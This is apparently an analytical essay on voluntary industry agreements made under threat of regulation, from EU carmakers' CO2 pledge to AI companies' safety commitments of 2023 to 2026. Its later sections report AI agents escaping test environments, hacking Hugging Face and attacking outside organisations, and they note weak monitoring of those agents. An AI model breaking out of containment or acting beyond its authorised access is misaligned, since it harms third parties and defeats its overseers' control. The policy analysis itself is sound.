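The threat thus more than doubled the offer. It might have achieved more if the Commission's industry department had not told the companies in 1996 that it was willing to reconsider the ministers' 120 grams. The department wanted to keep control of car policy. An agreement would also keep out the Parliament, which both the department and the carmakers expected to insist on a stricter limit. Hansen uses his model to warn about deals of this kind, in which officials bypass the legislature. However, Milor's documents all come from the industry, because the public archives are still closed, and carmakers often presented themselves as victims when lobbying.

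Japanese and Korean carmakers resisted the 140-gram target and offered a 25 per cent cut in emissions instead, which would have been easier for them because their cars already emitted more. The Commission told them they could volunteer or face a directive, a type of binding EU law, and they accepted 140 grams by 2009. European firms therefore had less reason to fear losing customers to rivals outside the agreement, though they could still lose them to a rival within it that did nothing to cut emissions.

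### Why nobody divided up the target

ACEA promised an average for all its members but did not specify what any one company had to do. Figures in a PSA memo show that the companies started from very different positions. The last two columns compare two ways of dividing the work.

| Carmaker | Grams per km in 1995 | Cut needed to reach 140 g | Grams per km after a 25% cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fiat | 169 | 17% | 127 |
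| PSA | 173 | 19% | 130 |
| BMW | 201 | 30% | 151 |
| Daimler-Benz | 227 | 38% | 170 |

A common limit suited Fiat and PSA, while an equal percentage cut suited BMW and Daimler-Benz. *Transparency Issues with ACEA Agreement*, a World Resources Institute analysis for investors, found the same split when it estimated the companies' costs under each approach.

The carmakers had secretly divided up their weaker offer of 1997, with a fixed limit for makers of ordinary cars and a 15 per cent cut for Porsche, Daimler-Benz, Volvo and BMW. They did not manage to divide up the stricter target. The makers of smaller cars refused to go below 140 grams to compensate for the larger ones, and the Commission's competition department had said that dividing the burden would be illegal. Milor found evidence that there was no secret division, although many outsiders assumed there was. The companies had dropped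 the question because arguing over it might have lost them the agreement.

They also arranged the monitoring so that the question would not come up again. ACEA gave the Commission only the overall average. In 1999 PSA objected to an internal ACEA document that listed progress by company, because it might open "the Pandora box" of burden-sharing. The companies feared that individual results would help the Commission write a law with separate limits for each type of car.

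This left each company with little reason to do its part, because doing less could neither damage its reputation nor lead to a fine. In the free-riding models, some firms can do extra work to prevent a law, but here the firms best placed to do so had refused in advance.

### How the carmakers missed it

ACEA's average was 178 grams when it made the promise, so reaching 140 in ten years required cuts of about 2.4 per cent a year. From 1998 to 2006, average emissions from all new cars sold in the EU fell by only 0.6 to 2.2 per cent a year.

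An easy interim goal made the shortfall harder to see. The agreement called for 165 to 170 grams by 2003, which required cuts of at most 1.5 per cent a year and left another 25 to 30 grams to cut in the last five years. ACEA met this goal comfortably, averaging 162.5 grams in 2003, but its average fell by only one gram between 2004 and 2006. These figures come from the European Commission's *Progress report on implementation of the Community's integrated approach* (2010), which adjusts them slightly for a change in the test.

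| Grams per km | 2000 | 2003 | 2006 | 2008 | 2009 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| European carmakers (ACEA) | 169.2 | 162.5 | 159.7 | 152.3 | 145.1 |
| Japanese carmakers | 179.6 | 172.0 | 161.4 | 153.7 | 142.6 |
| Korean carmakers | 184.2 | 178.7 | 164.3 | 151.5 | 141.8 |

ACEA's average was 152.3 grams in 2008, a cut of 18 per cent since 1995 instead of the agreed 25. The Japanese and Korean associations came within 3 grams of their target in 2009, but they had an extra year, a recession year when emissions fell sharply for everyone. In 2008 the three averages were almost the same.

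It is less clear whether the carmakers slowed down because they had stopped believing in the threat. Environmental groups complained that the Commission had not even drafted a law to use if the agreement failed. But a 1999 PSA document predicted that a law would pass exceptionally quickly if ACEA acted in bad faith. The carmakers could still reasonably doubt that any punishment would come soon. *How Clean are Europe's Cars?* (2009), a report by the environmental federation Transport & Environment (T&E), describes the failure as already quite clear by 2006. The Commission announced its plan for binding limits in February 2007, the law passed in April 2009, and the first fines could apply only to cars sold in 2012. The punishment came late enough to be worth risking, as in Glachant's model of broken promises.

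The EU could act faster on issues it considered more important. ACEA made a similar agreement on pedestrian safety in 2001, and the EU replaced it with a directive in 2003, as a precaution. In 1996, an official in the Commission's industry department had told PSA that CO2 was a lower priority than safety and the pollutants that harm health. The companies therefore had some reason to expect the EU to be patient on CO2.

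### What the 2009 regulation changed

The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EC) No 443/2009* (2009) replaced the shared promise with a binding target for each manufacturer, which was higher if its cars were heavier. The average for all new cars had to fall to 130 grams. Each target applied to 65 per cent of a manufacturer's new cars in 2012 and to all of them from 2015. The Commission had to publish every company's result each year.

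A company that missed its target paid €5 per car for the first gram over, €15 for the second, €25 for the third and €95 for each one after that. A company that sold a million cars and missed by 5 grams would have owed €235 million. From 2019 the charge was €95 per car for every gram over.

The regulation also allowed carmakers to form a pool and meet a combined target, as long as they let in any other manufacturer that asked and exchanged only a few basic figures. A company with high-emission cars could then pay a cleaner one to pool with it. The 1998 agreement had given companies no reason to do this.

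Average emissions from all new cars then fell much faster, by 3.2 per cent in 2008 and 5.1 per cent in 2009. By 2015 they were down to 119.5 grams, according to the European Environment Agency, well below the 130 that the law required. If emissions had kept falling at the 2000–2006 rate of 1.1 per cent a year, the 2015 average would have been about 146 grams.

The law doesn't account for all of the 27-gram difference. T&E attributes the fuel-saving models that carmakers introduced in 2008 to the coming regulation, record oil prices and new car taxes based on CO2. By 2010 more than half of the EU's member states had such a tax. The recession probably explains little of the fall in 2008, since car sales in the 15 older member states were less than 7 per cent below their ten-year average. It explains more of the fall in 2009, when buyers turned to smaller cars and several governments paid people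 to scrap old ones. The European Commission warned at the time that the decline might not continue once the economy recovered. However, it continued at about 3.3 per cent a year until 2015, which suggests that the law had a substantial effect of its own. The size of that effect is uncertain because there is no comparable market without the law.

All of these figures come from laboratory tests, and cars emit more on the road. The International Council on Clean Transportation, a research group, estimated that new cars emitted about 9 per cent more on the road than in the test in 2001, and about 42 per cent more in 2015. Applied to the official averages, those estimates mean that emissions on the road fell from about 185 to 170 grams, a cut of 8 per cent, compared with 30 per cent in the laboratory. Fines based on a test give companies a strong reason to do well in the test, and some of the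 law's apparent success came from better test results without matching cuts on the road. The regulation required the Commission to review the test by 2014, and the EU introduced a more realistic one in 2017.

### Plastics and paper

Carmakers had to spend money on savings that many customers would not pay for. In *Self-Regulation by Associations*, Heritier and Eckert (2008) studied recycling by the European plastics and paper industries. They asked whether industries need the threat of a law before they will cooperate at all, or only when an agreement shifts costs from some firms to others. They found that the threat of legislation prompted both industries to act but weakened once the agreements were in place. After that, results depended more on whether recycling was profitable.

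Paper mills already bought waste paper as a raw material, so a higher recycling target mostly meant doing more of something profitable. In 2000 the industry promised to recycle 56 per cent of the paper used in Europe by 2005, and an industry council reported on progress each year. The industry met the target.

The plastics agreement covered PVC, which builders use for pipes, floors and window frames. Recyclers have to collect old PVC from building sites, sort it and clean it, then compete with new PVC that is cheap to make, so a firm that recycled bore a cost its rivals could avoid. In 2000 four associations, representing PVC producers, their suppliers and the firms that process it, promised to recycle an extra 200,000 tonnes a year by 2010. Vinyl 2010, the body that ran the programme, reported only about 39,000 tonnes in 2005.

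The difference between the two industries supports the view that a threat matters most when an agreement is costly to keep. But the PVC industry caught up after the study appeared, and reported recycling about 261,000 tonnes in 2010, although recycling was still not clearly profitable. PVC producers also worried that governments would restrict the material itself, as environmental groups wanted, and a failed recycling programme would have strengthened those groups' case. A threat to an industry's whole market may last longer than the threat of a single law.

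### German agreements under an uncertain threat

In Germany, an agreement could succeed even when the government was unsure that it had the power to legislate. *The Rise and Fall of Voluntary Agreements in German Environmental Policy* (Töller, 2013) examined 13 areas of regulation between 1977 and 2005. In ten of them, European law was one reason the government chose an agreement. A voluntary promise by industry avoided the risk that a national ban on a harmful product would count as an illegal barrier to trade. It also avoided a possible wait of up to a year after the government proposed a ban, while the Commission prepared its own law.

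Germany phased out asbestos in construction through an agreement with industry. Denmark, the Netherlands and Sweden had banned asbestos around the end of the 1970s, and newspapers reported that it was killing 10,000 Germans a year. The German environment agency considered recommending a ban on some products in 1980 but held back, partly because it did not know whether the European Commission would allow one. The government negotiated with the industry instead. In 1982 the industry promised to reduce the asbestos content of building materials by 30 to 50 per cent, and in 1984 it promised to stop using asbestos in construction after 1990. It kept both promises, so builders had already stopped using asbestos when the government banned it in construction.

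The German threat had little legal force, but the companies could see their market disappearing. Neighbouring countries had closed theirs, and a European directive was on the way. The companies probably had more to gain by withdrawing in an orderly way than by resisting.

Laws eventually replaced most of the agreements that Töller studied, but rarely because the agreements had failed. The number of agreements is also a poor measure of how strong the threat of legislation was, since a minister who would rather not legislate may sign many. Germany adopted 6.8 a year from 1994 to 1998, when Angela Merkel was environment minister in a government that wanted to show business it was serious about deregulation. The number fell to 1.7 a year under her successor, Jürgen Trittin, a Green who preferred binding rules.

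### A threat that broke up an agreement

A believable threat can also do harm. *Political Contestation in the Shadow of Hierarchy* (Meyer 2012) describes an attempt to design a standard freight container for use within Europe. International shipping containers are a poor fit for European pallets, so transport firms had developed various incompatible boxes. Moving goods from a lorry to a train or barge often meant unloading and reloading them.

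In the mid-1990s, firms that combined road and rail transport began designing a common container in a committee of CEN, the European standards body. In 1997 they reached a preliminary agreement on a container that could hold up to 33 pallets, compared with 25 in its international equivalent, and could be stacked on barges and ships. Most other transport firms did not join the committee, because taking part required money and technical expertise and the standard would be voluntary.

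In 2003 the Commission tried to help by proposing to recognise the design as an official European standard and hinting that further laws might promote its use. It would not say what those laws would contain, and rumours spread of tax breaks for firms that used the new container and a ban on other containers after a few years. Firms took the hints seriously because the Commission's transport department had a reputation for imposing rules on them.

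Road hauliers and shipping and barge companies now joined the discussions, either to change the design or to stop it. Barge operators objected that many of their vessels could carry only three of the wider containers side by side instead of four, a loss of a quarter of their capacity. The consensus in the committee collapsed, and CEN never held a vote. The proposal also needed approval from the national governments and the Parliament, which gave opponents two more places to block it. The governments dropped it after one round of discussion. The Parliament supported it but reduced the container's width to fit ocean-going ships, so it could no longer hold the pallets. The Commission eventually lost interest too and withdrew the proposal in 2008.

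Meyer gives two reasons. First, theories of the legislative threat usually assume that every firm mainly wants to avoid a law, but some firms want a law that favours them over their competitors. The combined transport firms may well have welcomed one that made their design compulsory. Second, agreement had been possible only because the group was small and its members wanted similar things. The threat raised the stakes, which brought in firms that wanted something else.

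The container case damages the usual theory less than it seems to. The Commission threatened the carmakers with a law that all of them disliked, so they all wanted to avoid it. In the container case, it threatened to impose one group's design on the rest, and the firms outside that group could escape the law by defeating the design, without an agreement. The design might also have failed if the Commission had not intervened. Six years after the preliminary agreement, the committee had still not turned it into a standard that the wider industry used.

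### The number of firms or the strength of the threat

The four main cases differ in several ways at once.

| | Cars | PVC | Paper | Freight containers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Threat** | Strong at signing, then slow to arrive | Weaker after signing | Weaker after signing | Believable from 2003 |
| **Signatories** | About ten rivals, through one association | Many firms, through four associations | Many firms, through associations | None; a small group had agreed a draft |
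| **Target** | 140 g per km by 2008 | 200,000 extra tonnes a year by 2010 | 56% recycled by 2005 | One standard container |
| **Monitoring** | One average for all members | Committee that included EU officials | Yearly reports by an industry council | Never needed |
| **Cost of complying** | High and very uneven | High | Low | High for firms outside the group |
| **Result** | Missed, at 152.3 g | Slow start, then met | Met | Abandoned in 2008 |

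The cost of complying, and how unevenly it fell, fits the four outcomes better than the number of firms does. The paper industry had far more firms than the car industry and kept its promise, while the many firms involved in containers reached no agreement. But four cases can fit many explanations, and researchers tend to study conspicuous successes and failures.

Comparisons within the car industry are more useful because they hold more things constant. Japanese and Korean carmakers faced the same threat, target and deadline. The Korean association argued that it had too few exporting members to share the burden, yet the two groups finished less than a gram apart. That suggests the exact number of rivals made little difference, at least when both groups were small.

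The other comparison is between the European carmakers before and after the regulation. Roughly the same few companies went from cutting emissions by about 1 per cent a year to cutting them by 3 per cent or more, so having few rivals did not prevent progress. But the law both made the penalty much more certain and tied it to each company's own published result. A firmer threat against the industry as a whole might have worked just as well, or the companies might have kept waiting for one another. Nobody tried one change without the other, so the car case does not show which mattered more.

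## What AI companies promised governments from 2023 to 2025, and what they did

AI companies have made their promises to governments individually, so researchers can check each company's record, whereas Europe's carmakers let outsiders see only an industry-wide average. The AI companies signed three main agreements between 2023 and 2025.

| | White House commitments, July 2023 | Seoul commitments, May 2024 | EU code of practice, July 2025 |
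|---|---|---|---|
| **Origin of the text** | The Biden administration brokered it with seven companies | The British and South Korean governments announced it | Thirteen independent experts wrote it |
| **Signatories** | 7, later 16 | 16, later 20 | About 26 at first |
| **Main promise** | Test models, protect them and report on them | Publish a safety policy with risk limits, and stop if a model can't be kept within them | Use agreed methods to meet duties under EU law |
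| **After a breach** | No penalty in the text | No penalty in the text | Less benefit from signing, and fines if the company has broken the law |

### Eight promises to the White House

The White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023) lists eight promises. The companies would have staff and outside experts attack their models to find dangerous flaws, a practice known as red-teaming. They would share information about risks. They would protect unreleased model weights, the numbers a model learns in training, because anyone who steals them can run the model. They would also reward outsiders who reported flaws, make AI-generated audio and images recognisable, and publish reports on what their models could and could not do. The last two promises were to research risks to society and to use AI on problems such as cancer and climate change.

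The wording gave the companies a lot of discretion. They had to give "significant attention" to biological and cyber risks, but the document did not define how much testing was enough. Promises about particular models covered only those more powerful than anything on the market in July 2023, so a company could sign without changing any existing product. When eight more companies signed that September, the White House changed the threshold for them to each company's own most powerful model. Apple joined in July 2024.

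The administration offered nothing definite in return. German industry had made its climate pledges in exchange for a pause in regulation, whereas the White House announced that it was preparing an executive order and would seek legislation. The companies said they intended to keep their promises until regulations covering much the same issues took effect. In September the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) called the commitments a "bridge to government action".

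Nobody was assigned to check whether the companies complied. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *White House Announces Voluntary AI Governance Commitments from Seven Leading Companies* (2023) raised the possibility that the Federal Trade Commission could treat a broken promise as a deceptive business practice. President Trump revoked his predecessor's executive order on AI in January 2025 but did not cancel the companies' commitments.

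### How the companies scored

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) turned the eight promises into 30 yes-or-no indicators and applied them to all 16 signatories. The three indicators for the promise to protect model weights, for example, were whether the company stored the weights securely, had a programme to detect insider threats, and gave access only to staff who needed it.

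A company earned a point only if its own publications up to the end of 2024 showed that it had done what the indicator described. Leaks and press reports did not count. Two researchers separately scored each of the 480 combinations of company and indicator. They agreed on 363 (76 per cent), and the whole team settled the rest.

The average score was 53 per cent. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 per cent, followed by Anthropic at 80, Google at 77 and Microsoft at 73. Amazon and Meta each scored 67. Apple scored lowest, at 13 per cent, although it had signed only five months before the cut-off.

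| Promise | Average score |
|---|---|
| Make AI-generated audio and images recognisable | 92% |
| Report publicly on models | 64% |
| Research risks to society | 55% |
| Share information about risks | 53% |
| Red-team models | 35% |
| Use AI on society's greatest problems | 35% |
| Reward outsiders who report flaws | 34% |
| Protect model weights | 17% |

The paper also gives 23 per cent for model weights, because it scores Palantir, a data-analysis company, at zero on this promise in one part and gives it full marks in another. Either figure is the lowest score of the eight.

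The highest average score, for labelling AI-generated audio and images, is inflated because companies that made no audio or image models received full marks. Cohere, a Canadian developer of language models, got four of its 13 points this way. Excluding those four indicators would lower its overall score from 43 to 35 per cent. The eight companies that did make audio or image models averaged 84 per cent on labelling, which is still higher than the average for any other promise.

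All 16 companies described what their models could do, which sellers normally do anyway. Only OpenAI and Anthropic scored the point for sharing non-public information with the government, because they had agreed to let the US AI Safety Institute test their models. They were also the only companies to show that they had red-teamed for every type of risk on the White House's list. No company scored the point for helping citizens understand AI.

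### The Frontier Model Forum

The six highest scorers were the six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for AI safety. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded it in July 2023, the same month they promised the White House they would set up or join such a body. Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024. Members averaged 74 per cent, compared with 41 per cent for the other ten signatories.

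The association may have helped its members comply. It publishes guidance on carrying out their commitments, and the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Technical Report on Mitigations* (2025) describes the safeguards members use or are studying and the known weaknesses of each. But the six members are also among the largest AI developers, with the most people to run tests and write up the results. One of the 30 indicators gave credit for belonging to a forum that shares information about risks, which accounts for about 3 points of the 34-point gap between the two groups.

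Wang and colleagues also found that the companies that signed in July 2023 scored higher than those that signed in September, at 69 per cent compared with 45 per cent. This nearly repeats the previous finding, because the July group consisted of the six companies that later made up the Forum's membership, plus Inflection, which scored 37 per cent. The data therefore can't show whether early signing, membership or size made the difference.

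### What the scores leave out

A company may have scored zero only because it did not publish what it was doing. Of the eight promises, only the one on public reporting clearly required companies to publish much, and a company with excellent security has good reasons not to describe it. The 17 per cent score for model weights is therefore weak evidence that the weights were badly protected. The need for secrecy does not fully excuse the low scores, however, since at least one company published enough to earn the point on each of the three security indicators.

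A point does not prove good conduct either. Meta earned one for protecting children because it worked with two child-safety organisations, even though the encryption on its platforms makes child abuse harder to detect. Wang and colleagues gave credit for any documented step that met a minimum standard, because the White House had never defined what "protecting children" meant.

More importantly, the scores do not measure the effect of signing. OpenAI had more than 50 outside experts test GPT-4 before releasing it in March 2023, four months before promising the White House it would use outside testers. Wang and colleagues suspect that the first signatories scored well because the commitments fit how they already did business. Measuring the effect would require scores from before July 2023, or from similar companies that never signed.

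In 2024, Melissa Heikkilä of *MIT Technology Review* made a less formal check and reached similar conclusions. She asked the first seven signatories what they had done, and six replied. She found more progress on red-teaming and watermarks than on sharing information and letting outsiders report flaws.

### A promise to stop, made in Seoul

In May 2024, sixteen companies made a more demanding promise at a summit hosted by Britain and South Korea. Nine were American, and the others came from Canada, France, South Korea, the United Arab Emirates and China. *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (AGORA, 2024) repeats the eight White House promises as "best practices" and adds a promise by each company to publish a safety policy before the next summit, in France in February 2025.

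The policy had to set thresholds at which a severe risk from a model would be intolerable, and explain how the company would stay below them. If no safeguard could keep the risk below the threshold, the company promised not to develop or deploy the model.

As written, this is the most demanding promise in the three agreements, because a company that stops could fall behind its rivals. But each company chose its own thresholds and decided whether a model had crossed them. It could also change its approach, as long as it published its reasons. Governments would help to set the thresholds only "as appropriate", and they had no role in enforcing them.

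There was already some reason to doubt such promises. At the previous summit, in November 2023, four leading developers had agreed to let governments test their models before release. Politico reported in April 2024 that three of the four had not yet given the British institute that access, according to Computer Weekly's *16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments*.

### Who published a policy

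METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, has compared the resulting policies. Its first comparison, in August 2024, covered three, from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. By March 2025, a month after the deadline, METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) had added nine more.

This is better evidence of an effect than the White House scores, because there is a baseline and the increase came around the deadline. Some companies might have written a policy anyway, to prepare for European law or reassure customers, but it seems unlikely that so many would have done so within a few months of one another.

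Ten of the sixteen original signatories had a policy on METR's list, and IBM and Samsung had published similar documents. The list had nothing from Inflection, Mistral, Zhipu or the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi. In its December 2025 edition, METR still counted only twelve policies, although four more companies had joined the agreement since the summit. Elon Musk's xAI met the deadline with a draft. It said it would finish the policy within three months and took about six.

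Some of the published policies left out the central promise. METR compared twelve policies, leaving out IBM's and Samsung's documents. Nine had thresholds for dangerous capabilities, nine had conditions for halting deployment and eight had conditions for halting development. Only six of the sixteen original signatories had all three: Anthropic, G42, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. All twelve policies allowed for later changes.

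Governments did little about the gaps, partly because their priorities had changed. The companies' deadline was the French summit, which *Liberal Democracies Are Retreating From AI Safety* (Kraus, 2025) describes as concentrating on investment and economic opportunity. Britain, which had organised the commitments, elected a government in 2024 that promised to regulate the most advanced AI. That government had not done so when *From Turing to Tomorrow* (Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman, 2025) reviewed British policy.

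### How the policies changed

In April 2025, OpenAI added a clause to its policy allowing it to relax its requirements if a rival released a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. It said it would first confirm that the danger had changed and would announce any adjustment publicly. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its promise to hold back training unless it could guarantee adequate safeguards in advance. It argued that stopping on its own would help nobody while less careful developers carried on.

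Both companies publicly explained their policy changes, as the Seoul text requires, so it is hard to say that either broke the agreement merely by rewriting its policy. But a promise not to build a model beyond a certain threshold is worth much less if the company can revise the conditions when it gets close.

Accusations that a company broke its commitments have also been hard to settle. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and published its first safety report on the model about three weeks later. Sixty British parliamentarians accused the company of violating the Seoul commitments, and Google replied that it was honouring them. The commitments require companies to report publicly on their models but set no deadline, and they give nobody the authority to decide whether a company has complied.

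Public safety policies are now partly a legal matter, since California and the European Union both require the largest developers to have one.

### Why the European code is different

The EU's AI Act imposes duties on every company that offers a general-purpose AI model in Europe, with extra duties for the most advanced models. The code of practice sets out one way to fulfil them. According to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, independent experts prepared the code in a process open to many interested groups. They published it on 10 July 2025, about ten weeks late. Its chapters on transparency and copyright are for all providers, while the chapter on safety and security is only for the few with the most advanced models.

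A company that signs can prove it obeys the Act by showing that it follows the code. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the Commission will then focus on whether the company follows the code, and will at first assume good faith if a signatory needs time to adjust. A company that doesn't sign must prove its compliance another way, for example by comparing its own measures with the code's, and can expect more requests for information and for access to its models. A signatory may withdraw at any time, but the Act still applies to it.

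The code is closest to a public voluntary programme, since companies do not negotiate its terms with the government. Free-riding is much less of a problem than in Dawson and Segerson's model, because a company that refuses the code gains nothing from its rivals' signatures. Each company only has to compare the cost of following the code with the cost of satisfying the regulator in some other way.

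Meta refused to sign the EU's AI Code of Practice. Its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, said the code created legal uncertainty and went "far beyond the scope of the AI Act" (Euronews, *Meta rebuffs EU's AI Code of Practice*, 2025). xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, so it has to prove by other means that it meets its duties on transparency and copyright. About 26 companies signed at first, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. The Commission's list later had 21 names besides xAI, including all six of those developers but no Chinese companies.

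Signing also commits companies to an ongoing process, in which their representatives meet in a taskforce chaired by the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises the Act. At its fourth meeting, in July 2026, the taskforce discussed clauses that let a developer accept a danger because its model adds little to existing risks, such as those from rivals' models. OpenAI's clause about careless rivals rests on similar reasoning. Digital Magazin's *Brüssels KI-Büro zieht rote Linien für riskante Modelle* reports that the AI Office will accept such clauses only in exceptional circumstances and with strict evidence. Under the Seoul commitments, a company only has to explain the change.

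### Enforcement since August 2026

The Act's duties for these models began to apply in August 2025, but the Commission could not investigate companies or fine them until 2 August 2026. In *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, Mätzler, a lawyer who represents model providers, describes the supervision during that year as very cooperative. The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August.

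One set of requests concerned security, outside testing and the monitoring of models after release. The other went to more than 30 companies that had neither published a summary of their training data nor taken part in informal talks with the AI Office. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* puts the maximum fine for ignoring or misleading the AI Office at €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover.

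So a binding law also left gaps in a year when nobody could enforce it. Some of the 30 companies may not have been in breach, because the Act gives companies until August 2027 to bring models released before August 2025 into compliance.

A more serious case began in July 2026, when OpenAI revealed that its models had broken out of a test and hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. More than 700 AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own, took part. Anthropic disclosed that its Claude model had reached the internet during testing and attacked three organisations.

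OpenAI and Anthropic had both signed the code, which commits them to report serious incidents. According to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026), Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said they had sent reports, but that the Commission still lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press. It had therefore sent them further questions in November, including how many incidents there had been and which had taken place in Europe. She added that the companies sometimes did not know what their agents were doing, and a company cannot report an incident it has not noticed.

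Several campaign groups and researchers made a related criticism that month in an open letter to EU leaders. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) summarises their argument that the most demanding duties depend on what companies declare about themselves, so the EU should develop its own ways to check claims about computing power and test results. The White House scores had the same weakness, because they relied on what companies chose to publish. The AI Office, however, can demand documents and run its own tests on a model.

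In early December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported that the Commission was planning formal proceedings against both companies, possibly that month or in January. The Commission had officially sent only requests for information.

The Act may not cover the incidents, because it has research exemptions and the models were still being tested. A Commission official quoted in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* argued that the Act does not apply during testing but does once a model escapes and affects the European market. The companies could challenge this reading in court. The Commission also has to consider Washington's reaction, since President Trump has accused the EU of using its technology laws to target American companies.

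## The White House accord of September 2026

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives of six AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page agreement. ("Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's new official name for all AI.) The companies promised to set up safety controls and have outsiders audit them, and the government promised nothing definite in return. The United States has no federal counterpart to the EU's AI Act. In the four months before the signing, the administration had tried other ways of dealing with AI companies, including one that was much tougher.

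### The June order on reviewing new models

Trump planned to sign an executive order on AI security on 21 May but rejected the draft a few hours beforehand, reportedly because David Sacks, his former chief adviser on AI, had raised concerns. He signed a new version on 2 June. An analysis by the lobbying firm BGR, *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), calls the new version scaled back, but Lennett's *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (2026) describes the two texts as nearly identical.

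In *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), Trump gave federal agencies 60 days to develop a classified test of how well AI models can hack and to design a voluntary framework for early government access to some models. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) would use the test to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". Under the framework, a developer could give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners", which officials would help the developer choose. Trump added that nothing in this part of the order authorises compulsory licensing.

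Under the order, the 30-day period ends when the developer's partners get the model, which is before public release. News reports often described the period as a wait until public release. Thirty days is a maximum, so a developer could offer less.

The agencies finished on time, and the White House briefed the companies on 4 August but did not publish the framework. Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework* pointed out that uninvited companies would find it hard to decide whether to join. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private*, reported that smaller developers were unhappy. According to 高 (2026), in the Chinese business outlet Yicai's *白宫召集AI巨头闭门会，美版AI模型监管框架确定了？*, officials told the companies at the meeting that the tests would not yet cover open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify.

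### Escaped models and calls for a slowdown

While officials were still working on the framework, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their models had broken into other organisations' systems. The Hugging Face attack also compromised four accounts at other companies, according to Techlusive's *OpenAI uncovers more AI agent escapes while probing Hugging Face security breach* (2026), which summarises Reuters reporting. OpenAI then found further escapes in its records, although those agents apparently never left its network.

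The two companies gave different explanations. The Straits Times' *OpenAI says AI models went rogue during testing* reported that OpenAI's models had found a way out of what the company called a "highly isolated environment". Anthropic blamed a setup error that had left a test connected to the internet. Claude had been told there was no connection, so it took the real systems it found to be part of the exercise. Anthropic admitted that closer monitoring could have revealed the problem sooner. Ordinary checks can catch a setup error, but a model that looks for a way out is harder to contain.

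In September Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned and said that people building AI sincerely believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. On 12 September Dario Amodei published a call for a slowdown, and Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk of xAI agreed with him, according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026).

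Two days later Trump asked when the leaders of an industry had ever called for regulation that would bankrupt them, and called the idea that AI would destroy the world a hoax. House Speaker Mike Johnson argued that the United States would lose the race with China if Congress rushed to regulate. Sacks told the companies to regulate themselves. "Stop pretending you need anyone else's permission," he wrote in a post quoted in CBS News' *As AI rhetoric heats up, Congress stalls on action*. His answer makes sense for a safeguard that a company can adopt alone, but it does not help a company that would slow down only if its rivals did too.

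### The bill that failed on the day of signing

Some senators wanted a law. In mid-September, Reuters' *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026) described talks between John Thune, the Republican majority leader; Ted Cruz, the Republican chair of the Senate Commerce Committee; and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat. They were considering a "duty of care" that would let the commerce secretary send in government auditors and demand proof that a developer was taking reasonable precautions. Reuters thought the idea was unlikely to succeed because Trump had suggested that existing powers were enough. *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reported that the talks had stalled by 29 September.

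That same day Mark Warner, a Democrat, asked the Senate to pass the Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act of 2026. His bill would have set up an AI Safety Board in the Commerce Department, with power to set enforceable standards, and required developers to let the board examine new models before release. Warner asked for unanimous consent, which fails if any senator objects, and Cruz objected (Belmore, *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection*, 2026; Roll Call, *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House*, 2026).

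Cruz said the bill would give the board and the Commerce Department too much authority, and that he would prefer a role for independent judges. He also wanted any federal law to deal with the growing variety of state laws. Brian Schatz, a Democrat who co-sponsored the bill, asked whether companies heading for the largest stock market flotations in history would put safety ahead of their share price.

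Because one objection is enough to block a bill this way, the episode does not show how a vote would have gone. Two weeks earlier, Republican Rand Paul had used the same procedure to stop a fellow Republican's bill requiring a "kill switch" in advanced AI (News, *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks*, 2026).

In July, members of both parties introduced a stronger bill, the FRONTIER Act, in the House of Representatives. It would let the commerce secretary restrict or suspend a company's AI development if it posed an "imminent catastrophic risk", and require companies to accept reviews by independent organisations. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that the bill's main Republican sponsor, Jay Obernolte, hoped for a committee hearing in November and thought a combined package of AI bills could be ready for a vote in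 December. So when the companies signed the accord, several bills were pending but none was close to becoming law.

### What the companies signed

Trump signed the accord with Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Jensen Huang of Nvidia, Greg Brockman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI. AP's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* notes that xAI had become part of SpaceX, Musk's rocket company. In December the White House named SpaceX instead of xAI, which left the number of signatories at six. Amazon and Microsoft had joined the White House commitments of July 2023 but did not sign the accord, although Jeff Bezos of Amazon attended the White House lunch on the day of the signing.

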